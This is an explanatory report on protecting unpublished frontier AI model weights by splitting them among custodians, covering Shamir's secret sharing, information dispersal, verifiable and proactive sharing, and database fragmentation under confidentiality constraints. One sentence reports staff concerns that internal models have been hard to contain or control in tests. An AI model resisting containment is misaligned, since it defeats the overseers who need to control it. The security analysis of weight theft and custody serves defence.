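# Splitting frontier AI model weights among custodians with secret sharing

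## What would be split, and among whom?

Splitting model weights among custodians means dividing the file that holds a trained AI model and giving each piece to a different person or organisation, so that none of them can use the model alone. The weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. A large language model turns a text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by big tables of weights, one layer after another, and produces a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. Everything the trained model can do, from translating a letter to breaking into a web server, depends on these numbers and on its architecture, the plan that fixes how many layers there are and how the tables connect.

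The custodians are the people or organisations that hold the pieces. One might be the company that trained the model, another a government agency or an independent institute. The aim is that no custodian alone can obtain a dangerous capability, such as expert help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Keeping the whole file from each custodian is not enough, because a custodian may still get the capability from a large enough part of the file, from the running model's answers, or by training a new model on the same data.

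Cryptographers worked out in the 1970s how to divide small secrets such as encryption keys. Database researchers later found ways to divide a table so that no single server holds a damaging combination of columns, but neither group was designing for neural networks.

### Why a copy of the file is enough

Training a frontier AI model costs far more than running it. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a report on securing model weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who steals the finished weights avoids that cost, along with the work of gathering data and refining the training methods. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of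 one). At that price, $1,000 buys about 150 million words. The architecture is not much of an obstacle, since an engineer can memorise it and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. These figures are from 2024 and the models have since been overtaken, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that the comparison would hold even if the figures were well off.

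How big is the file? Take a model with one trillion weights and store each one as a 16-bit number, which is 2 bytes:

10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes.

At two bytes per parameter (one learned number), a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The French company Mistral has put a model of this size online for anyone to download (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026), and would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision.

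Files this large are probably easier to guard, as RAND assumed, because copying them takes time and shows up on a network, but they can be made smaller. Mistral also released a quantised version of Large 4, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and Stanciuc reported that it runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. So a thief with inside access might have less to move than the original file, and would not need a data centre to run the model.

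The safeguards on a hosted service do not apply to weights copied off the developer's servers. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes closed models as ones that users reach only through the developer's interface, which lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. The logs, account bans and filters that scan requests are separate from the weights file and stay on the developer's servers. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and that protection is in the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can undo it with further training. The developer also cannot recall a copy. Leading models have already leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice; RAND pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Because published weights cannot be recalled either, splitting makes sense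 only for weights that nobody has published, and dividing Large 4 among custodians now would achieve nothing.

One current reason to care who holds unpublished weights is that leading AI companies may keep their strongest models internal. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can safely be released. Insiders are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

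Internal use leaves the complete file with one company, whose executives, some employees fear, will choose profits over safety. Anyone who can break into that company could also reach the file, and the Financial Times has described Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Split custody would address both worries. It would do much less about another that Mills's sources raised, that the models themselves have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Dividing the stored weights determines who can start a model, but once the custodians agree to start it, it will behave just as it would have under a single owner.

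### Bitwise and structurewise methods

Kapusta and Memmi's *Data protection by means of fragmentation in various different distributed storage systems* (2017) surveys designs that protect data by splitting it and storing the pieces in different places. It sorts the designs into two groups, "bitwise" and "structurewise", and the difference matters a great deal for neural networks.

A bitwise method splits a file without regard to what its bits represent, so it works the same way on a frontier model as on any other file. It turns the file into n unrecognisable pieces, called shares, any k of which are enough to restore it. In the strongest schemes, a share on its own looks random. The best-known example is the secret-sharing scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A bitwise method treats all the places that store the shares as equally trustworthy.

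Structurewise methods split data according to what it means. In a hospital table, for example, a list of patients' names may be fairly harmless, and so may a list of diagnoses, but the hospital must protect the two together. It therefore puts names on one server and diagnoses on another, both in readable form. Each readable piece is called a fragment, and the rule that certain columns must never be visible together is called a confidentiality constraint.

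A server can work with the fragment it holds. Kapusta and Memmi noted that a query which touches only one fragment runs much more efficiently than the same query on encrypted data, and that a fragment which reveals nothing confidential needs no specially secured storage. The holder of a share, by contrast, can do little more than keep it safe and give it back.

But the owner must write the rules, saying which sets of data types are confidential. Kapusta and Memmi counted this dependence on the user among the biggest problems of the structurewise approach. They also warned that combining two or more harmless fragments may reveal something secret. For example, if postcodes are stored with diagnoses and a village has only one resident under thirty, separating out the names does little to protect that resident's privacy.

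A weights file seems to fit both descriptions. It is a string of bits, so bitwise methods apply to it unchanged. It also has a structure of layers and tables, and some models use only part of their weights at a time. According to Stanciuc, Mistral's Large 4 uses 52 billion of its trillion parameters, or about 5 per cent, for each task. Such parts are harder to hand out as fragments than columns are, because they have no labels to show what is sensitive. Anyone at the hospital can tell from the heading "diagnosis" why that column is sensitive. A table of numbers in the fortieth layer of a language model has no heading, so whoever wrote a confidentiality constraint for it would first have to find out what those numbers contribute, alone and together with all the others. Bitwise methods don't require that research, but nobody can use the pieces until enough of them are combined.

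### Four things a holder might learn

A custodian or a thief could learn four different things about a model, and a method that protects one of them may leave another unprotected.

The simplest thing to split is the stored weight file, the full 2 terabytes on disk. Anyone who can read this file has the model, and bitwise secret-sharing methods suit it well.

Someone might also hold only part of the file, because a custodian was given some readable layers or an alarm interrupted a thief halfway through the copying. It is not obvious what part of a neural network is worth. It could be nearly useless, or its holder could repair it cheaply with some further training. A useful measure is the recovery cost, which is the computing needed to turn what someone holds into a model about as good as the original, as a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. If the original training run took $78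 million of computing, the figure for GPT-4, a recovery cost of 1 per cent would mean that the holder needed $780,000 of computing to get a working copy. For someone who holds random-looking shares, but too few to restore the file, the recovery cost is 100 per cent, because the shares are no help at all.

A developer can also learn a model's behaviour without access to the weights file, by putting many questions to the model and training another on the answers. This technique is called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say that Moonshot trained one of the models they list, Kimi K3, partly on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's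 Claude Fable 5. According to Reuters, Moonshot describes K3's performance as approaching that of Fable.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of K3's ability came from those answers, and Moonshot still had to train 2.8 trillion parameters of its own. Even so, the agencies conclude that distillation on this scale significantly shortens development times and lowers training costs. Even if five custodians guarded their shares perfectly, anyone with an account on the model they jointly run could copy much of its ability by training another model on its answers.

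The last thing to protect is the training data. Some of the data may be sensitive, such as medical records or laboratory notes on dangerous viruses, and a holder could read them directly or train a new model on them. Splitting can help only with data that the developer alone controls. RAND left training data out of its analysis partly because developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators. Private data, however, often come as tables and documents that people can read and label, so structurewise methods have much more structure to use than they do with weights.

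### Thieves, custodians and coalitions

If the whole file sits in one place, an outside thief who starts with nothing needs only one successful break-in. Under a threshold rule, written k-of-n, any k of the n custodians can reconstruct the secret but any k−1 cannot, so the thief needs k successful break-ins.

Some arithmetic gives a feeling for the gain. Say there are five custodians, any three can restore the weights, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year. If the break-ins are independent of one another, the chance that the thief gets at least three shares is

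10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or a little under 1 per cent, against 10 per cent for a single holder with the same defences. The independence is doing nearly all the work in that sum. If all five custodians run the same storage software and the 10 per cent is the chance that someone finds a hole in it, the thief gets either every share or none, and the risk is back at 10 per cent.

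A dishonest custodian has an advantage because it already holds one piece legitimately. Kapusta and Memmi distinguished three levels of trust. Trusted machines may see the original data. A "curious-but-honest" holder follows the agreed procedure but studies whatever it stores. An untrusted holder may also break the procedure, for instance by submitting a corrupted piece when the others try to restore the file. Secret sharing protects very well against curious holders. The custodians need additional checks to guard against corrupted pieces, and if one custodian refuses to take part, they need enough willing ones to reach the threshold without it.

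Several custodians who pool what they hold form a coalition. The mathematics is the same whether they cooperate willingly or one attacker has compromised them all. With five custodians and a threshold of three, ten different trios could restore the model without the others' knowledge. Fragments are more vulnerable to coalitions, because even two holders may be enough to defeat the protection. Kapusta and Memmi described a database design that divides a table between two storage providers and stays private only "as long as they do not ally together", a condition they thought hard to guarantee in real life.

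Splitting the weights also requires trusting a party that may not be a custodian. Every system in Kapusta and Memmi's survey has at least one trusted element, where the splitting and rejoining happen. For a frontier model, that element is at first the developer, who has the complete weights when training ends. If the developer secretly keeps a copy, dividing the weights among custodians does not protect them. Later, the trusted element is whichever machine reassembles the weights to run the model, unless the custodians can find a way to run it in pieces. RAND pointed out that commercial models normally have to be available online at all hours. The weights of a model in that kind of service would almost always be assembled.

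## What does threshold secret sharing guarantee for a file as large as a model?

Adi Shamir designed his scheme for encryption keys, which are a few dozen bytes long. A 2-terabyte weights file is about sixty billion times longer. The guarantee does not weaken with length, so a coalition with too few shares of a model learns no more than one with too few shares of a key. But longer files require more storage and more random numbers. Cryptographers have found several ways to reduce these requirements, most of which give up some secrecy.

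### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, with keys given only to the six scientists outside that group. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks and keys.

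Two points fix a straight line, but any number of lines run through a single point. Three points fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k−1, meaning its highest power of z is k−1. Shamir put the secret where the curve crosses the vertical axis and gave each custodian a different point on the rest of the curve.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide without ever leaving the set. The simplest fields consist of the remainders after division by a prime number p. Modulo 17, for instance, the numbers run from 0 to 16, and 21 counts as 4. To split a secret s among n custodians with threshold k, the dealer (whoever does the splitting) goes through these steps:

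1. Pick a prime p larger than both s and n.
2. Draw k−1 random numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to p−1.
3. Form the polynomial q(z) = s + a₁z + a₂z² + … up to the power k−1, working modulo p.
4. Give custodian number i the value q(i) as its share.

Any k custodians can then work out the polynomial from their points, which mathematicians call interpolation, and read off q(0), which is s.

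Take a 2-of-3 split modulo 17 with the secret 11. The threshold is 2, so the polynomial is a straight line and the dealer needs a single random number for its slope. Say it comes out as 5. The line is q(z) = 11 + 5z, and the shares are

q(1) = 16

q(2) = 21 = 4 (mod 17)

q(3) = 26 = 9 (mod 17).

Suppose the first and third custodians meet. The line changes over the two steps between their points by 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 5, and one step back from the first share gives 16 − 5 = 11.

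From its own share, the first custodian knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 16 modulo 17. If the secret is 0, the slope is 16; if the secret is 1, the slope is 15; and so on up to a secret of 16 with a slope of 0. Each of the seventeen possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope, so the share fits every secret equally well. With ordinary whole numbers, the second custodian would hold 21, the secret plus twice the slope, and could conclude that the secret is odd because twice the slope is even. Modulo 17, the sum may have wrapped around, so the custodian can't draw that conclusion.

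Cryptographers call this property perfect secrecy. A coalition below the threshold holds shares that are equally likely under every possible secret, so no amount of computing power helps it learn anything about the secret. This holds even if the secret doesn't look random, which matters because a network's weights tend to cluster around zero. A custodian may already know that, but it learns nothing more about the weights from its share.

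Shamir advised cutting a long secret into short blocks and sharing each block separately. He suggested 16-bit arithmetic, and each weight in the 2-terabyte file is 16 bits, so the dealer would build a trillion polynomials, one per weight. Each polynomial needs fresh random numbers, because if the dealer used the same slope for two weights, any custodian could subtract its share of one from its share of the other and get the exact difference between the weights.

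George Blakley published another threshold scheme the same year. The secret is a point in space, and each share is a plane through it. Three planes meet at that point, but two meet in a line, and the secret could be anywhere on it. Shamir thought Blakley's scheme somewhat less efficient, and for bulk data the difference is large because each share is k times as long as the secret. A 3-of-5 split of the weights under Blakley's scheme would take 30 terabytes.

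### Why perfect secrecy costs 10 terabytes

No scheme can have smaller shares than Shamir's without giving up perfect secrecy. If two custodians in a 3-of-5 split pool their shares, every possible file is still possible. A third share then determines the file, so it must be able to take at least as many values as there are possible files, which makes it at least as long as the file. In the small example, when the first share is 16, the second must be 15 minus the secret, modulo 17, which differs for each of the seventeen secrets.

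Five custodians of a 2-terabyte model therefore store 2 terabytes each, or 10 in all. That fits on five portable drives, which cost very little compared with training the model. Resch and Plank, in *AONT-RS* (2011), called this kind of sharing unsuitable for bulk storage where cost or speed matters, and they were surely right about a company storing all its customers' files.

Supplying the randomness is harder. A 3-of-5 split uses two random numbers for every weight, so the dealer needs 4 terabytes of them. Shor, Yadgar and colleagues (2018), in *How to Best Share a Big Secret*, timed random number generators on an ordinary eight-core server. Linux's generator, which gathers noise from the machine's surroundings, produced 1.15 megabytes a second, and Intel's hardware generator produced about 55. At those speeds, generating 4 terabytes would take 40 days with Linux's generator or 20 hours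 with Intel's. They concluded that generating true randomness is too slow for real storage systems, but they were considering systems that encode data continuously. A developer who splits a finished model once can wait 20 hours or use several machines.

A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers that look random, would be faster. One built on AES, the standard cipher, ran at 3,380 megabytes a second in the same tests and would finish in 20 minutes. But the secrecy of the shares would then depend on the strength of AES, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed. Krawczyk remarked in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) that most working versions of perfect schemes are also secure only against attackers with limited computing power, either because they use such a generator or because the dealer encrypts the shares to send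 them. To keep perfect secrecy in practice, the developer would probably have to send the drives by courier.

### Cheaper ways that rely on a cipher

If secrecy will depend on a cipher anyway, the simplest approach is to encrypt the weights under a random 32-byte key and split only the key with Shamir's scheme, so each custodian keeps a 32-byte share. This gives computational secrecy, which holds as long as nobody can break the cipher with a feasible amount of computing. The encrypted file must still be stored somewhere. A single copy takes 2 terabytes, and losing it destroys the model even if the custodians keep the key safe. Giving every custodian a copy brings the total back to 10 terabytes.

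*Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (Michael Rabin, 1989) describes a way to store a file in several places without keeping whole copies. The method, called information dispersal, turns a file into n slices, each 1/k of the file's length, so that any k of them can restore it. In a 3-of-5 split of a 2-terabyte model, each slice is about 667 gigabytes and all five take up 3.3 terabytes.

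Dispersal can use the same polynomials as Shamir's scheme, with data in place of the random numbers. Suppose 11 and 5 are two numbers from the file. The line 11 + 5z again yields 16, 4 and 9, and any two of these slices are enough to recover both numbers. But without randomness, even a single slice reveals something about the data. The first custodian knows that the two numbers add up to 16, which cuts the 289 possible pairs to 17, and if it guesses one number correctly, it can work out the other. Equal inputs also produce equal slices, so patterns in the file survive, which Resch and Plank illustrated with a bitmap picture. Some dispersal codes are even less secret because they store the original data unchanged in the first k slices and put the redundancy in the rest, so three of the five custodians would each hold a readable third of the model.

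Krawczyk's dealer therefore encrypts the file under a random key, disperses the encrypted file, and shares the key with Shamir's scheme. Each custodian gets one slice of the encrypted file and one key share. With a threshold of three, any three custodians can rebuild the encrypted file, recover the key and decrypt. Two custodians can learn nothing about the key from their shares, and without the key they could not read even the whole encrypted file. Krawczyk proved that anyone who could learn something from two custodians' holdings could use the same method to break the cipher, since the two key shares are just random numbers that an attacker could have made up. In his example of a database on five servers with a threshold of three, total storage was 66 per cent more than the size of the database, compared with 400 per cent more when Shamir's scheme was applied to the whole database.

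Resch and Plank's AONT-RS does away with the separate key shares. It builds on Ron Rivest's all-or-nothing transform, a scrambling step that anyone with the whole output can undo, but that reveals nothing useful about any part of the message to someone missing even one block. Rivest's *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* (1997) proposed a version in which the sender encrypts the message under a random key, computes a fingerprint from all the encrypted blocks, combines the fingerprint with the key and appends the result. Someone with every block can recompute the fingerprint and extract the key. Resch and Plank apply a faster variant before dispersal. A coalition with too few slices can't rebuild the whole package, so it can't compute the fingerprint or recover the key.

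Such a system can store a file as large as a model. Resch and Plank described a museum of broadcasting that stored 40 terabytes of usable data this way, twenty times the size of our model, at eight sites in a 10-of-16 split. However, Shor and colleagues noted that a client who keeps the hidden key can decrypt individual slices that hold encrypted data. This is convenient for a museum, but it means that a model developer who secretly kept the 32-byte key could read a third of the weights with the help of a single custodian.

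Ramp schemes, an older family of designs, save space without a cipher. The dealer fills part of each polynomial with data and the rest with random numbers. If any three of five custodians can restore the file, for example, the dealer might put two blocks of data and one random number into each polynomial. One custodian then learns nothing about the data, two learn part of the information, and three learn everything. Krawczyk objected that one can measure how much a ramp scheme leaks, but not how useful the leaked information is. That worry seems fair for weights. Two custodians would have one equation for every pair of weights, and if they also had a rough copy of the model, such as a heavily quantised one, those equations might let them make it more accurate.

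For the 2-terabyte file and a 3-of-5 split, the designs compare as follows.

| Method | Each custodian stores | Total storage | What two custodians can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme on the whole file | 2 TB | 10 TB | Nothing |
| Ramp scheme, two data blocks to one random number | 1 TB | 5 TB | Half of the information |
| Dispersal alone | 0.67 TB | 3.3 TB | Two thirds of the information |
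| Krawczyk's scheme | 0.67 TB and 32 bytes | 3.3 TB | Nothing, unless they break the cipher |
| AONT-RS | 0.67 TB | 3.3 TB | Nothing, unless they break the cipher |
| Shared key, one encrypted copy elsewhere | 32 bytes | 2 TB | Nothing, unless they break the cipher |

The last three depend on a cipher, and Smith (2024) argues in *Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores* that this matters. An attacker can steal encrypted data today and keep it until someone breaks the cipher, and re-encrypting the original does not protect the stolen copy. No one has proved that any such cipher is unbreakable. But Smith acknowledges that AES has withstood more than twenty years of attacks, and his concern is archives that must stay secret for a human lifetime or longer. By the time anyone breaks AES, if anyone does, today's frontier model will probably have little more than historical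 value. Computational secrecy therefore looks good enough for weights, though perhaps not for the medical records in a training set.

A more practical difference is how much data a thief has to take. Sharing the whole file with Shamir's scheme means stealing 2 terabytes from each of three custodians, compared with 667 gigabytes from each with Krawczyk's. If the custodians share only a key, the thief needs three 32-byte strings, each short enough to photograph or copy onto a slip of paper, and one copy of the encrypted file, which its keepers may not guard closely because it is useless on its own. RAND's hope that size would help protect the weights then applies only to the encrypted file. Krawczyk's scheme seems better than sharing only a key on this count, and it requires only 1.3 terabytes more storage than a single encrypted copy.

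### Wrong shares and cheating dealers

Everything so far assumes that people distribute and return the correct shares. In the 2-of-3 example, suppose the third custodian submits 10 instead of its true share, 9. It and the first custodian then compute a slope of 14 and a secret of 2, and the first custodian can't tell from the result that it is wrong. The third custodian knows that adding 1 to its share shifts the result by 8, so it can subtract 8 from 2 to get the real secret, 11, while the first custodian has only the false one.

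Krawczyk's remedy has the dealer fingerprint every slice and key share so that the custodians can discard altered ones. As long as three of the five are honest, they can restore the file whatever the other two submit. He gave no proof for this part, and companies were already selling storage systems of this kind when Bellare and Rogaway analysed it fourteen years later in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals* (2007). They found that the fingerprinted scheme can fail if the cipher has only the one property Krawczyk mentioned. Under a standard idealisation of the fingerprint function, the scheme is sound if the cipher also keeps an attacker from recovering its key, as ciphers used in practice do.

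Fingerprints from the dealer don't protect the custodians if the dealer cheats. A developer that resented the arrangement could hand out shares that do not lie on the same polynomial, and the custodians would discover this only when they needed the model. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check the shares at the start. In Paul Feldman's version, the dealer raises a fixed number to the power of each coefficient of the polynomial, modulo a large prime, and publishes the results. These powers are easy to compute, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the coefficients from them is infeasible on ordinary computers.

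The running example needs a second prime, here 103, and uses 64 as the fixed number. The dealer's polynomial was 11 + 5z, so it publishes 64¹¹ = 14 and 64⁵ = 93, both modulo 103. The second custodian, whose share is 4, computes 64⁴ = 61. It then combines the published numbers, using its position on the line, 2, as the exponent on 93, and gets the same result, 14 × 93² = 61. The results would differ if the dealer had given it any other share. With numbers this small, anybody could find the exponents by trial, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

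Feldman's scheme would expose the model if a developer applied it to each weight separately. The scheme publishes a disguised form of the secret, and the disguise works only if there are too many possible secrets to try. A 16-bit weight has just 65,536 possible values, so anyone could make a table of their disguised forms and look up every weight. Torben Pedersen's variant avoids this by mixing in extra randomness. A developer could instead apply verifiable sharing to the 32-byte key, which also avoids a trillion rounds of slow arithmetic.

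The check proves only that the shares are consistent with each other. A developer could distribute shares that pass it but reconstruct the key to an older model, or to 2 terabytes of noise. The custodians therefore need separate evidence that the encrypted file contains the right model.

### Refreshing the shares

If the shares never change, the risk of theft grows over time, because a thief can keep each stolen share while collecting more. In the earlier example, each of five custodians had a 10 per cent chance of losing its share in a given year, and the chance that a thief got three of them in that year was a little under 1 per cent. After five years, each custodian has had a 41 per cent chance of losing its share, and the thief's chance of holding at least three is about 33 per cent.

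Shamir had already noticed that the dealer can switch to a new polynomial with the same secret, which makes old shares useless in combination with new ones. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), showed how the custodians can do this themselves, without the dealer and without reconstructing the secret. Each custodian picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, and gives each custodian the polynomial's value at that custodian's position. Each custodian adds the values they receive to their old share, then erases the old share. The secret doesn't change, because all the added polynomials are 0 at zero.

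In the 2-of-3 example, say the custodians' random lines add up to 7z. The shares 16, 4 and 9 become 6, 1 and 13, which lie on the line 11 + 12z. A thief who took 16 from the first custodian before the refresh and 1 from the second afterwards would compute a secret of 14 instead of 11. The two stolen shares are compatible with every possible secret.

A thief therefore has to reach the threshold within one period. Herzberg and colleagues gave the example of a secret that must last five years. With weekly refreshes, the attacker has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough places. In the example above, refreshing once a year reduces the 33 per cent to about 4 per cent, and refreshing weekly reduces it to roughly 1 in 46,000. As before, these figures assume that the break-ins are independent, and they also assume that the thief is gone by the time of each refresh. Herzberg and colleagues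 assumed that administrators would expel an intruder by rebooting the compromised machine. Smith called this step "magical", since a custodian may not know that anyone has broken in. He preferred later protocols that can pass the secret to a new set of custodians, possibly with a different threshold. Each old custodian splits its own share among the new ones, who combine what they receive into new shares of the original secret.

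All this favours sharing a key over sharing the file. In a refresh, each custodian sends every other custodian a number as long as its share. Five custodians with 2-terabyte shares would send 40 terabytes in total per refresh, while with 32-byte key shares they would send 640 bytes plus some signatures. The custodians don't have to refresh the encrypted slices, because a thief with all of them still needs three key shares from the same period.

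Refreshing also depends on custodians deleting their old shares, which nobody can verify. A former custodian who kept an old share can't restore the model alone, but three who kept shares from the same week can do so years later, whatever the current custodians do.

### Before the split and after the reconstruction

Verifiable sharing does not stop the developer from keeping copies of the weights. The developer's machines will have stored the weights during months of training, along with intermediate versions and any backups its engineers made. The threshold guarantee begins only when all these copies are gone, and the custodians must either trust the developer's claim that they are or find a way to inspect that doesn't depend on the mathematics.

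Secret sharing does not protect the model once the custodians have put it back together on a machine. Shamir's example was a company that requires three executives to approve every cheque. Each executive has a card with one share, and a signing device reads three cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir pointed out that the device doesn't need to be guarded against inspection, because it holds no secret between uses. That works for a key that exists for a fraction of a second, but a model has to stay in memory for as long as anyone is using it, unless the custodians can compute on their shares without joining them.

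Anyone who controls that machine during the session can copy the weights, after which the threshold protects nothing. Refreshing the shares afterwards doesn't help, because the thief no longer needs any. If the custodians share an encryption key instead of the weights, the leak is smaller and harder to notice. Krawczyk warned that once the holders have reconstructed a key, everything ever encrypted under it is exposed too. The custodians can encrypt the model under a new key after every session, but anyone who kept the old encrypted file and saw the old key already has the weights. In effect, a 3-of-5 rule requires three custodians to agree to the first use, but after that the model's secrecy depends on everyone who had access to the machine.

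## How do confidentiality constraints protect a database split by columns?

Secret sharing would not suit a hospital that keeps its patient records with an outside provider, because staff search the records all day. If the hospital encrypted the whole table, the provider could not pick out the rows that answer a query, so the hospital would have to download and decrypt everything for each search. Database researchers therefore looked for ways to leave most columns readable while hiding sensitive combinations of columns.

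### Two servers that must not communicate

*Two Can Keep a Secret*, a 2005 paper by Aggarwal, Kenthapadi and seven others, proposed dividing a database between two servers, neither of which the owner has to trust. The owner divides the columns so that the contents of either server alone do not breach anyone's privacy.

*Confidentiality Protection in Large Databases* (De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the design with a table of six people, listing their social security numbers, names, races, jobs, salaries and insurance. The owner considers the social security numbers sensitive on their own. Names must not appear with salaries or insurance, salaries must not appear with insurance, and race, job and insurance must not all appear together. One server gets the names, races and jobs, and the other gets the salaries. Neither can store the insurance column in readable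 form, because the first holds the names and the second holds the salaries. The owner therefore encrypts each insurance figure and each social security number under its own key, and sends the encrypted values to the first server and the keys to the second. As in a 2-of-2 split, neither server can recover these values without the other.

The owner also needs to put the rows back together, so both servers store the same row numbers. Row 1 contains Alice, a teacher, on the first server and a salary of 40,000 on the second. If the two companies ever combine their rows, they get the entire table. They learn what Alice earns, and they can decrypt her social security number because one has the encrypted value and the other has the key.

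*Distributing Data for Secure Database Services* (Ganapathy, Thomas and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to more than two servers. In the example, a third server could store the insurance column in readable form. But each additional server adds a company that could match its rows with another company's. *Separation of Duties for Multiple Relations in Cloud Databases* (Bollwein and Wiese, 2017) applied this splitting to databases with several tables, where the sensitive combination may involve columns from different tables.

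### Constraints, fragments and encrypted remainders

Ciriani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues (2007), in *Fragmentation and Encryption to Enforce Privacy in Data Storage*, objected that nobody can realistically guarantee that two servers will never communicate. They wanted a split that would be safe even if one provider stored all the pieces. Their model has become the standard way to describe the problem, and they explain it with this hospital table, in which DoB is the date of birth, ZIP is the American postcode and SSN is the social security number:

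| Name | Illness | Physician | DoB | ZIP | SSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hellman | hypertension | M. White | 3 January 1981 | 94142 | 123-45-6789 |
| B. Dooley | obesity | D. Warren | 7 October 1953 | 94141 | 987-65-4321 |
| C. McKinley | hypertension | M. White | 12 February 1952 | 94139 | 246-89-1357 |
| D. Ripley | obesity | D. Warren | 3 January 1981 | 94139 | 135-79-2468 |

Database theory calls the columns attributes. In this model, a confidentiality constraint is simply a set of attributes. The hospital has seven:

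- c0 contains only SSN.
- c1 to c4 each pair Name with one other column, which is DoB in c1, ZIP in c2, Illness in c3 and Physician in c4.
- c5 and c6 each combine DoB and ZIP with a third column, which is Illness in c5 and Physician in c6.

The constraint c0 is a singleton constraint, meaning its column is sensitive by itself. The other six are association constraints, such as c3, which keeps names apart from illnesses. The last two are there because someone who knows a patient's date of birth and ZIP code can often work out the name, for instance from a public register. Name and SSN need no joint constraint because c0 already hides every SSN. Any constraint that contains a smaller one is redundant, and Ciriani and colleagues leave these out.

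The owner can satisfy an association constraint by separating its columns, since only the combination is sensitive. For a singleton constraint, the owner has to encrypt the column, because data such as social security numbers is sensitive even on its own.

A set of fragments is called a fragmentation. For the hospital, Ciriani and colleagues arrive at three:

{Name}, {DoB, ZIP}, {Illness, Physician}.

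The server stores each fragment as its own table, called a physical fragment, with the fragment's columns readable and all the other columns encrypted together in one extra field. In the table for {Illness, Physician}, Dooley's row contains "obesity", "D. Warren" and an encrypted block containing the SSN, name, date of birth and ZIP code. Before encrypting each block, the owner mixes in a random number called a salt, which the server stores next to the block. The salts don't have to be secret. They make rows with the same contents look different after encryption, so nobody can match or count them.

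Each physical fragment contains the whole table, with some columns in plaintext and the rest encrypted, so the server needs only one fragment to answer a query. Suppose a doctor wants the names and SSNs of D. Warren's obesity patients in ZIP code 94139. The server searches the third fragment for "obesity" and "D. Warren" and returns two encrypted blocks. The hospital's software decrypts them, finds that only Ripley lives in 94139, and discards the other block. The three physical fragments together take up about three times as much space as the original table.

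A fragmentation is correct if it meets two conditions:

1. No fragment contains all the attributes of any constraint (c ⊈ F for every constraint c and every fragment F).
2. No attribute appears in more than one fragment (Fᵢ ∩ Fⱼ = ∅ for any two different fragments).

The first condition also keeps singleton attributes out of every fragment, so SSN appears in none of the three. The second prevents anyone from joining fragments. If the hospital added the date of birth to the third fragment, the result, {DoB, Illness, Physician}, would break no constraint by itself. But Dooley is the only patient born on 7 October 1953, so anyone could match that date across both fragments and learn that the patient from ZIP code 94141 has obesity, a link that c5 forbids. Hellman and Ripley would be somewhat safer because they share a birthday.

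The fragments can all sit on the same server because they share no columns or row numbers. The owner must also shuffle each fragment's rows separately, or anyone could match them by position. Security now depends on the hospital's software, which has the decryption key, rather than on keeping two companies separate, as in the two-server design. The hospital could split that key among custodians with Shamir's scheme, but the software would need it back for nearly every query.

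### Looking for the fewest fragments

The hospital could satisfy all its association constraints by giving every column its own fragment. With those five fragments, however, the server could search by illness or by physician but not by both at once. Ciriani and colleagues therefore want as few fragments as possible, with every column readable somewhere unless it is sensitive by itself.

There are 52 ways to group five columns, so a computer can try them all, but there are about 52 trillion ways to group twenty. Finding the smallest number of fragments is the same problem as colouring a hypergraph, where each column is a dot, each fragment is a colour, and no constraint may have all its dots in one colour. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Under a standard assumption, no fast method can even guarantee a result reasonably close to the smallest number.

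Ciriani and colleagues settle for a minimal fragmentation, one in which merging any two fragments would break a constraint. They find it by placing one column at a time, starting with the column that appears in the most unresolved constraints:

1. Name appears in four constraints, more than any other column, so it goes first and gets its own fragment. That deals with c1 to c4.
2. DoB and ZIP each appear in the two constraints that remain. DoB goes next. It can't join Name because of c1, so it starts a second fragment, which deals with c5 and c6.
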